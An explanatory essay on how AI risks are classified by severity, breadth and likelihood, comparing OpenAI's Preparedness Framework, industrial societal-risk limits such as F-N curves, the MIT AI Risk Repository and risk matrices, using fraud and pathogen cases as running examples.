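# Catastrophic severity and everyday impact in AI risk classification: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its alternatives

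## What do severity, breadth and likelihood mean when an AI risk is classified?

AI risk classification sorts the harms that artificial intelligence could cause into groups, so that developers, legislators and researchers can handle each group by its own rules. Many of them now separate catastrophes from everyday harms. A catastrophe is something like a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help. Everyday harms come from ordinary use and are limited in each case, such as a wrong answer about a medicine or a job application that a biased program rejects. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes this distinction in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages the gravest risks of its most capable models. The framework covers only "severe harm", which has to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tests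 for many lesser harms separately.

How an AI risk is classified depends on how bad the outcome would be (severity), how many people it would affect (breadth) and how probable it is (likelihood). People often don't distinguish these when they call something "a big risk". The people who write classifications sometimes don't either, so the terms need defining first.

### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also includes the chance that the source will do damage. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to a passenger on a liner. The paper expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards reduce a risk but never eliminate it.

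The distinction matters in practice for AI because developers mostly measure what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability is a source of risk, not itself a risk. Suppose a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Whether anyone dies depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, whether the user has a laboratory and the skill to work in it, and how fast doctors notice an outbreak. Touzet and colleagues call such a chain of steps from hazard to harm a "scenario".

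Harm is the damage at the end of a chain of events. *Name it to tame it*, a post by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, breaches of labour and intellectual property law, and damage to property, communities or the environment as harms.

Official definitions of risk agree closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 use nearly the same wording. None of the three definitions mentions the number of people affected. The British government's National Risk Register takes a similar approach. According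 to Touzet and colleagues, officials place threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. Breadth has no separate axis, so it can count only as part of impact or likelihood.

Breadth, the number of people harmed, tends to be counted as part of severity. For example, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, assessed the hazard of a language model whose text encodes bias for or against particular groups. Khlaaf scored its severity as "critical", a level that covers injuries to multiple people and consequential errors for many individuals, and its likelihood as "occasional", a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

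### Severity and breadth are separate properties

Severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens, whatever its probability. Breadth is how many people a harm reaches across all its occurrences. The two overlap when one event has many victims, since a million deaths make the event both more severe and broader. They no longer overlap if severity is defined as the effect on each person.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a local group and the whole world to future generations. Severity has three grades: imperceptible, endurable and crushing, where crushing means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Four AI cases fall in quite different places on the grid.

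| Case | Effect on each person | Breadth | How the harm arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Crushing: death or grave illness | Millions of people, perhaps worldwide | One connected event |
| Biased hiring tool | Endurable: a lost job, lost income | The disfavoured applicants at every employer that uses the tool | Many separate decisions |
| Fatal medical error | Crushing: death | One patient | One event |
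| Mildly wrong answer given to millions | Imperceptible for nearly everyone | Millions of people | Many separate conversations |

How severe a harm is tells you very little about how many people it affects, and the reverse is also true. A patient who dies of a medical error is harmed as severely as someone who dies in a pandemic, but the error affects only one person. A mildly wrong answer may reach as many people as a pandemic does, though hardly any of them notice it.

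Grey and Segerie put algorithmic bias in hiring among individual and local risks and engineered pandemics among catastrophic ones. Their rough threshold for "catastrophic" is a tenth of the world's population, which is far higher than most others. A California law, for example, uses the word for risks that start at about 50 deaths or serious injuries. A hiring tool bought by thousands of firms could pass many numerical thresholds for breadth without killing anyone, so whether it counts as a "large" risk depends on whether the classifier means severity or breadth.

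Small losses can also add up to very large totals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. The average loss was roughly $19,000 per complaint, which is painful for a household but negligible for a national economy. These figures cover internet crime generally, with or without AI. They are also a minimum, since the paper cites an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

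Severity is hard to put in numbers. Money is the usual common unit, but it measures damage to property better than lost privacy or a weakened democracy. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) mentions a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully sent abroad, though few people would take €400 as a measure of what privacy is worth. The paper suggests ranking harms instead, since a regulator can often say that one harm is worse than another without saying by how much.

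*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a scale of this kind with five levels, each illustrated with examples of different types of harm. The lowest level, "negligible", covers minor injuries, financial losses under $10,000 and a brief local power cut. These examples let experts compare harms as different as a power cut and an insult, although someone still had to decide that the two belong at the same level.

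### Likelihood needs an event and a period

Likelihood is the probability that an outcome happens within a stated period. The number is hard to interpret unless both the outcome and the period are clear.

Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in every million conversations, and people hold a billion conversations with it in a year. The chance of harm in any one conversation is 0.0001 percent, but at least one such harm during the year is practically certain, and the expected number is 1,000. A company could truthfully report either probability. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where a single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the accumulated effect of many posts on many users becomes a high risk. The breadth of an everyday harm therefore often disappears from an assessment when someone chooses "per interaction" as the unit.

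Likelihood is also hard to estimate for rare events, because there may be no past cases to count. A frequentist treats probability as the share of past trials in which an event occurred, and so may assign zero to an event that has never been observed. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and revises it as evidence arrives, so the estimate stays above zero even when no cases have been recorded. Gasiola and colleagues warn that the frequentist interpretation rewards a company for collecting little data, because a harm that nobody records gets a probability of zero. They sensibly recommend estimating probability under several interpretations, but this leaves a regulator with several numbers and no rule for choosing among them.

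### Expected harm, and what it leaves out

The standard way to join likelihood and severity is to multiply them and add up the results over every possible outcome. Gasiola and colleagues give the formula under the name "expected risk":

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is one possible outcome, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and Σ is the sum over all outcomes. The result is an average severity, in the same unit as s(E).

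One hypothetical hazard is a plague that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people and in other years kills nobody. A second hazard, for comparison, kills exactly 100 people every year.

- Rare plague: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year.
- Steady toll: 1 × 100 = 100 deaths a year.

The two hazards have the same expected harm, so they are equally bad to someone who cares only about the average over a very long time, but they differ in almost every other way.

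After a century, the steady toll has reached 10,000 deaths, each a case to study, while there is about a 99 percent chance that the rare plague has killed nobody. Even a plague ten times as likely would have about a 90 percent chance of causing no deaths in that time, so the record hardly helps anyone tell a 1-in-10,000 hazard from a 1-in-1,000 one.

For the same reason, it is harder to learn whether a fix for the plague has worked. If engineers halve the steady toll, next year's count falls to 50 and they know that the fix worked. Halving the chance of the plague also prevents 50 expected deaths a year, but nothing visible changes, so they have to judge the fix by reasoning about the scenario or testing parts of it.

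No one can bring back the dead in either case, but courts can compensate 100 families, a manufacturer can withdraw a product, and hospitals can keep working in the meantime. A million deaths in one year could overwhelm the hospitals, insurers and governments that repair depends on, and people would get their first clear lesson only after the damage was done.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the product on these grounds. They preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, listing scenarios with both values for each. They drew the list as a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The curve for the rare plague stays at 1 in 10,000 up to a million deaths, while the curve for the steady toll stays at certainty up to 100 deaths and then drops to zero. Expected harm is the area under the curve, which is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't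 show the difference in shape.

Multiplying likelihood by severity is still useful where events are frequent enough to count. Anterola and colleagues use this method to propose limits for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They calculate expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. With invented figures, 10,000 attempts a year, a 2 percent success rate and $50,000 of damage per success give $10 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and changes nothing else, the total becomes $20 million, and the harm attributable to AI is the extra $10 million. The number of attempts and successes accounts for breadth. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number for biological weapons, and even their cyber inputs are their own illustrative assumptions.

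### What happened and what could have happened

Severity can describe actual or possible harm. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time, the realised severity is zero, but the potential severity is a death, perhaps several if the same software runs on every ward.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) has separate words for the two. Actual harm makes an event an "AI incident", with "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster" as its graver forms. Potential harm makes it an "AI hazard" or a "serious AI hazard", and the latter, in the wording that techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* passes on to British technology firms, is one that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". (In this vocabulary a hazard can be an event such as the nurse's near miss, which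 is wider than Kaplan and Garrick's ocean.)

Complaints, injuries and court cases provide a record of the realised severity of everyday harms, while catastrophic risk classes rest mostly on potential severity. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

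Potential severity has no natural limit, though, because an analyst can nearly always make a scenario worse by adding another failure. Under the OECD's term "plausibly", the analyst must judge where to stop. The assessment also depends on what the analyst knows. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, a man in Los Angeles would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know there was a rattlesnake inside. Anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was dangerous.

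### Taxonomies, frameworks and thresholds

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named groups, mainly so that researchers and policymakers can check that they haven't overlooked any. According to Grey and Segerie's summary, one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they emerge during development or after deployment, and whether anyone intended the outcome. None of these criteria concerns severity, so a taxonomy can be thorough without showing which risks could be catastrophic.

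A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for finding and managing the most severe risks of its most capable models. These rules usually commit the company to certain measures if a model reaches a certain point. Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, developers promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies and found capability thresholds in nine of them, according to Anterola and colleagues.

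A capability threshold is the "if" in such a rule. It describes a level of ability, such as being able to give an untrained person real help in making a known biological weapon. Developers test their models against it before release, and outside evaluators and regulators can use it to check a company's promises. A risk threshold, by contrast, marks how much risk is acceptable. A model may cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk because few people have access to it or its safeguards work. A model that crosses no capability threshold may still give millions of people bad advice.

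## Why keep rare catastrophes apart from common harms?

The plague that might kill a million people and the hazard that kills 100 people every year have the same expected harm, so a separate class for catastrophes needs another justification. Its defenders can argue that societies can't learn from catastrophes by trial and error, that past records understate the average loss, that systems need to be tested for rare harms before release, and that frequent small problems would push rare, large ones off a shared list. All four arguments are partly right, but they mostly support studying the two kinds of harm with different methods, and none shows that a death in a catastrophe matters more than any other death.

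### Learning from accidents

Many safety rules exist because something went wrong. After a plane crash, investigators work out the cause and the manufacturer changes the design. This works when accidents are small enough to recover from and frequent enough to study. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that there is little data of this kind for the most capable AI systems. Estimates of their risks have to come mostly from modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. They also advise a wider margin of safety where a harm is larger and harder to reverse.

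It isn't clear how severe an accident must be before regulators can no longer learn from it. The 1984 chemical accident at Bhopal in India killed an estimated 3,000 people and severely injured over 200,000. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, counts it among the disasters that drove European policy on industrial hazards. That death toll would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, yet regulators learned from the accident. The argument therefore applies fully only to outcomes that nobody could recover from, and it is weaker near the lower end of what developers and laws treat as catastrophic. Smaller events can also supply part of the missing evidence, which is why Koessler and colleagues want companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm.

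Past records are also misleading when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. Imagine a hazard that causes exactly one accident a year. Nine accidents in ten kill one person, nine in ten of the rest kill 10, nine in ten of those left kill 100, and so on up to a maximum of a million. A typical decade would look like this:

1, 1, 1, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

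A typical decade has 19 deaths, or 1.9 a year. A typical century has ninety accidents with one death, nine with 10 and one with 100, which makes 2.8 deaths a year, and a typical millennium averages 3.7. The true average is 6.4, more than three times the decade's average. A decade's record therefore usually gives too low an estimate, though a decade that happened to include an accident with 1,000 deaths would give one that is far too high, at more than 100 a year.

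A few years before Bhopal, Dunster, a deputy director general of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), said that releases of toxic chemicals had caused fairly few deaths compared with the disaster that could occur if all the circumstances were adverse.

Too few large AI accidents have happened to show whether losses from AI are heavy-tailed. The possibility that they are is a good reason to add modelled scenarios to the record of past accidents, but an analyst can do that without putting catastrophes in a separate category.

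### Testing and ranking

Common harms are much easier to measure than rare catastrophes. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 test runs have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one failure, and the company can keep counting failures after release. For an event with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, the same assurance would take about 30,000 years of observation. Developers therefore have to look for the preconditions of a catastrophe before release, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues add that much of the risk could stem from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model, which gives developers obvious times to test.

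Tests for common harms shouldn't wait for data from everyday use, because users suffer the harm while the company collects it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, assesses devices during clinical trials. The agency extrapolates from the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. It does this even though a faulty device usually hurts one patient at a time. Everyday uses of AI may also lack a record to measure against. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), developers are deploying AI in emergency response, collision avoidance and clinical triage, where there is no accident history to derive an acceptable failure rate from.

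Whether common harms crowd out rare catastrophes depends on how people rank problems. A company that sorts them by number of complaints will never reach a hazard that has produced none. But a single list could instead rank problems by expected harm, and a rare plague would then tie with a steady toll that has the same expected harm. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in measuring different risks in one unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, because a company can then spend its safety resources consistently. A protected class for rare catastrophes makes most sense where nobody can produce a credible estimate for the rare event, since managers competing for money are likely to do worse with a guess than with a well-documented complaint.

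### How industrial regulators limit large accidents

Industrial regulators separated the two kinds of risk long before AI developers did. They distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a year, from societal risk, the chance of an accident that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis.

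An individual's risk doesn't depend on how many other people are exposed. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. On average, 1,000 such cars would cause one death a century and 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year, but each driver would face the same risk in both cases.

Limits on societal risk usually concern deaths in a single accident. Regulators plot them on a frequency-number or F-N curve, which is the curve that Kaplan and Garrick drew, with deaths as the damage. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator then draws a limit line that the curve should stay below:

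F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α determines how fast the tolerable frequency falls as deaths rise. An accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2.

The Dutch line for industrial installations has C = 0.001 and α = 2. The British regulator, HSE, published only one point. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's now-withdrawn advice for inspectors of major-hazard sites, assumed that this point lies on a line with α = 1, which gives C = 0.01.

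| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit (per year) | British limit, extended with α = 1 (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

At 1,000 deaths, the HSE and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 10,000. Part of the gap arises because the limits serve different purposes. HSE's marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable, while Dutch authorities use theirs as a reference and have to justify a plant's risk whether it falls above or below the line. HSE's figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid for burst dams or crowd crushes, so it would be a poor guide to AI.

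The steeper Dutch slope reflects public aversion to large accidents. People may react more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a statistical way to express this caution, which adds three standard deviations (a measure of how far outcomes spread around the average) to the expected number of deaths. TU Delft compares a system with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing one person to a system with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 100. Both have an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 deaths for the first and 1 for the second. The first system then scores 0.31 and the second 3.01, so the rare large accident counts almost ten times as much.

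This kind of extra caution can produce odd results. Suppose one plant has a 2-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 9-in-a-million chance of killing 10. The first plant crosses the Dutch line and the second doesn't, even though the second has 45 times the expected deaths. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE mentioned research that questioned giving explicit extra weight to larger accidents, and told inspectors to use expected deaths instead. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that even Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences give each death the same weight, however many people die at once. The precedent supports a separate limit for large accidents much better than any particular degree of extra caution.

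### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers and regulators adopt limits of this kind. For example, a risk threshold might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The company would then model how its system could lead to that damage and work out the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which triggers extra safeguards.

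Most decisions would still rest on capability thresholds, because a developer can test what a model does far more reliably than it can estimate how many people will die. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not settle them automatically. The estimates would still correct a fault they find in existing practice, which is that companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and much less how likely that harm was. A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict, because a capable model may still pose little risk.

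Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy in the paper is to divide the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, each person would judge how much the model helps with one stage: forming the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use, or releasing it.

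A regulator would have to settle the scope before it could choose a number:

- **Scenarios.** A limit for one scenario should be stricter than a limit for several together. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same overall.
- **Period.** A limit on harm within 12 months would suit company planning but miss biological weapons that take several years to develop.
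- **Causes.** A limit on direct effects would cover harm to users and attacks by criminals, but not the losses of workers whom AI displaces.

Koessler and colleagues report that regulators in other industries often set separate limits for individual and societal risk. For AI, they suggest that limits on frontier developers may be especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. The case for separation therefore depends on who can be held responsible as well as on severity. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool can sue the employer, but when a terrorist misuses a chatbot, its developer is the only company left to hold responsible.

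The paper gives no figures of its own for AI, and existing limits vary too widely to help much. The acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across the industries and countries it cites. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no AI developer that explicitly stated a tolerable probability for a given severity, whereas American aviation allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described capability thresholds as the usual way to decide what is acceptable. Many of these thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to describe help with a biological weapon, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considers such phrases too vague to enforce consistently.

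### The case against separation

When catastrophic risks have their own strict rules, they can easily take priority over everyday harms, so that people whom AI has already harmed rank below people whom it might harm one day. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that warnings of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, divert funding and policy attention from job losses and bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy parties in the global North set the priorities and present existential risk as the most important risk, while people elsewhere already suffer from misinformation.

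The industrial precedent partly addresses this, because its limits all apply at once. The Dutch flood committee's method calculates three acceptable failure probabilities, based on individual risk, societal risk and economics, and uses the strictest. In TU Delft's worked example, the individual limit is strictest for small areas where a flood would kill up to 10 people, and the societal limit is strictest where many could die. Protection against large disasters therefore adds to the protection of individuals and can't replace it. An AI framework would need a similar rule, so that a bad result on everyday harm could also stop a release.

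Regulators can't set every priority by numbers alone, either. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which HSE would often regard as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, putting their tenants, who were often young, at risk.

Separation is harder to justify because one system often causes both kinds of harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help with thousands of petty frauds and with an attack on a power grid. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the present harms of AI can also make existential risks worse. If so, a team that studies only catastrophes would miss some of their causes. Catastrophe estimates also lack data, and another team is likely to hold the records of small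 incidents that could supply some.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Besides making a moral claim, some critics make the factual claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

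Participants in three treatment groups each read five news headlines and their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups only in content. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

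The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level after a correction for testing many hypotheses, which reduces the chance of mistaking a fluke for an effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale 1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
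| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (scale 1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (scale 1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (scale 1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, they would have lowered the ratings of immediate risks. The only rating that fell was perceived impact in Study 2, which dropped by 0.42 points with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce the fall. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading and more cautious than their title. Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

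*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. If warnings of extinction hardly mobilise the public, they are unlikely to distract people from their other worries. However, reading five headlines once is a weak treatment, and years of alarming news coverage could have a different effect.

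Public concern is also poor evidence about what companies and legislatures do. A participant can give high ratings to both extinction and biased hiring, because worrying about one doesn't make it harder to worry about the other. But a safety team that spends a month on biological weapons tests can't spend the same month on bias, and a parliament has limited time for AI bills. The experiments didn't study the executives, donors and legislators who make these choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation.

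Institutions have paid attention to existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the summit that Britain's prime minister convened in 2023, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. These examples don't show that everyday harms received less money or time as a result, since both might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. To find out, researchers would need budgets, staff numbers and legislative agendas from before and after catastrophic risk became prominent, but companies rarely publish their budgets and staff numbers in enough detail.

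## In what ways can a classification keep the two apart?

A classification can handle catastrophic AI risks and everyday harms in four main ways. It can sort them by cause or subject regardless of size, rank them all on a single scale of size, score each on several dimensions, or set a severity threshold and move any risk that passes it to a separate document. All four lose information, which is easiest to see by applying each to the same two cases.

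In the fraud case, a criminal clones a woman's voice, phones her father and talks him into sending $19,000, about the average loss in the FBI's internet crime figures. In the pathogen case, a terrorist with little training uses a model's help to grow and release a virus that could kill millions of people.

### Sorting by cause or subject

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks collected from existing lists and frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sorted 1,506 of these into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and left out the rest because the descriptions had too little detail or didn't fit their definition of a risk.

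The fraud case belongs in subdomain 4.3, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The pathogen case belongs in 4.2, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, or in 7.2, on AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues accept such overlaps because some risks span several domains.

The two cases therefore get different labels, but not because of the size of the harm. Subdomain 4.3 includes student plagiarism as well as financial fraud, and 4.2 includes simple malware as well as biological weapons. The repository's other classification, by cause, intent and timing, doesn't separate the cases, because in both a human does the harm on purpose after deployment.

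Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't capture likelihood or severity in their repository. The number of entries on a subject is a poor substitute. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier version of the repository with the risks developers mention in model documentation and with press reports of real incidents. Malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share of incidents, but researchers and developers both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. Ranking subjects by the number of entries would therefore put fraud too low.

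Even the domain labels are debatable. When Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the repository's risks into the seven domains, its choices matched the researchers' own coding 83 percent of the time. Many of the mismatches involved risks that fit two domains equally well.

Sorting by subject gives broad coverage. The frameworks in the repository address 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and one addresses only a single subdomain, so a company can use the full list to find risks it has forgotten. But the list doesn't show how the risks compare, so a company with money for only one project can't use it to choose between subdomains 4.2 and 4.3.

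### One ladder of size

Grey and Segerie also sort risks by cause, and both cases would count as misuse. But they add three levels of severity. Individual and local risks affect particular people or communities. Catastrophic risks affect about 10 percent of the world's population or more, but allow eventual recovery. Existential risks destroy humanity or permanently prevent it from reaching its potential.

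The threshold counts everyone affected, not only those killed. Grey and Segerie give the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as an example of a catastrophe. The world had roughly 1.8 billion people at the time, so deaths alone were between 3 and 6 percent of the population, and the flu meets the threshold only if the count includes people who fell ill and survived.

The fraud case is on the lowest rung, but the pathogen case is harder to place. A virus that infected 100 million people and killed five million would fall far short of the threshold of ten percent of the population, which is more than 800 million people today. It would also be much too large for the lowest rung, which Grey and Segerie describe as reaching up to hundreds of thousands of people.

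They probably don't mean the 10 percent strictly. They also write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions of people", and one of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system, though only India and China each have more than a tenth of the world's population.

A bigger problem is that the ladder has only one dimension, so whoever builds it has to combine the number of victims and the harm to each of them into one position. If deepfake scams took $20 each from a billion people, the number of victims would pass the threshold, though hardly any of them would suffer much. If the ladder counted deaths instead, a fraud that ruined a billion people without killing anyone would stay at the bottom. Bostrom's grid avoids this problem by giving scope and severity separate axes.

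The top rung also uses a different criterion from the one below it. A risk becomes catastrophic because of how many people it affects, but existential because nobody could recover from it. That boundary suits the argument about learning from accidents, but it means the ladder doesn't rank risks only by size. None of the rungs takes likelihood into account.

### Severity and likelihood in a matrix

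A risk matrix brings likelihood in. It is a table with levels of severity on one axis and levels of likelihood on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high, usually shown as green, yellow or red. Matrices are very common. The World Health Organization uses one for acute public health events, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) mention in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*

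A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But a rater would call a one-ounce spill negligible and a 10-pound spill marginal or critical, so the first leak gets a medium rating overall and the second a high one.

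Deepfake fraud resembles the small leak. Each case is minor by national standards, and once the rater has chosen the top frequency level, further cases don't change the rating.

The example comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a paper that also proves that a matrix can be worse than random guessing. To see how, take a matrix with only two levels on each axis. Severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that is low on both axes gets a low rating, one that is high on both gets a high rating, and the other two combinations get a medium rating. Now suppose that the more severe hazards are rarer, according to this rule:

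frequency = 0.75 − severity

The true risk of each hazard is its frequency multiplied by its severity.

| Severity | Frequency | Rating in the matrix | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The hazard rated low has more than twice the risk of the other two. Among all hazards that follow the rule, every one rated low has a true risk above 0.125 and every one rated medium has a true risk below it. A manager who always dealt with the medium hazard before the low one would be wrong every time, while one who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

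The rule is artificial, but it reflects a realistic pattern. Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe hazards to be rarer in most settings where people use risk matrices, because risk managers have worked hardest to prevent them. Everyday harms and catastrophes fit this pattern.

The underlying difficulty is geometric. Hazards with equal expected harm lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since higher severity has to be offset by lower likelihood. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts across them, and some hazards in a higher-rated cell will have less expected harm than some hazards in a lower-rated one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proof, sets out three modest requirements that Cox places on a matrix:

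- Every red hazard should have more expected harm than every green one.
- A small increase in severity and likelihood shouldn't turn a green hazard red without passing through yellow.
- Hazards with equal expected harm should get the same colour, at least in the red and green cells.

Cox showed that only one colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets these requirements. Every cell with the lowest severity or the lowest likelihood is green, the cell with the highest severity and likelihood is red, and the rest are yellow.

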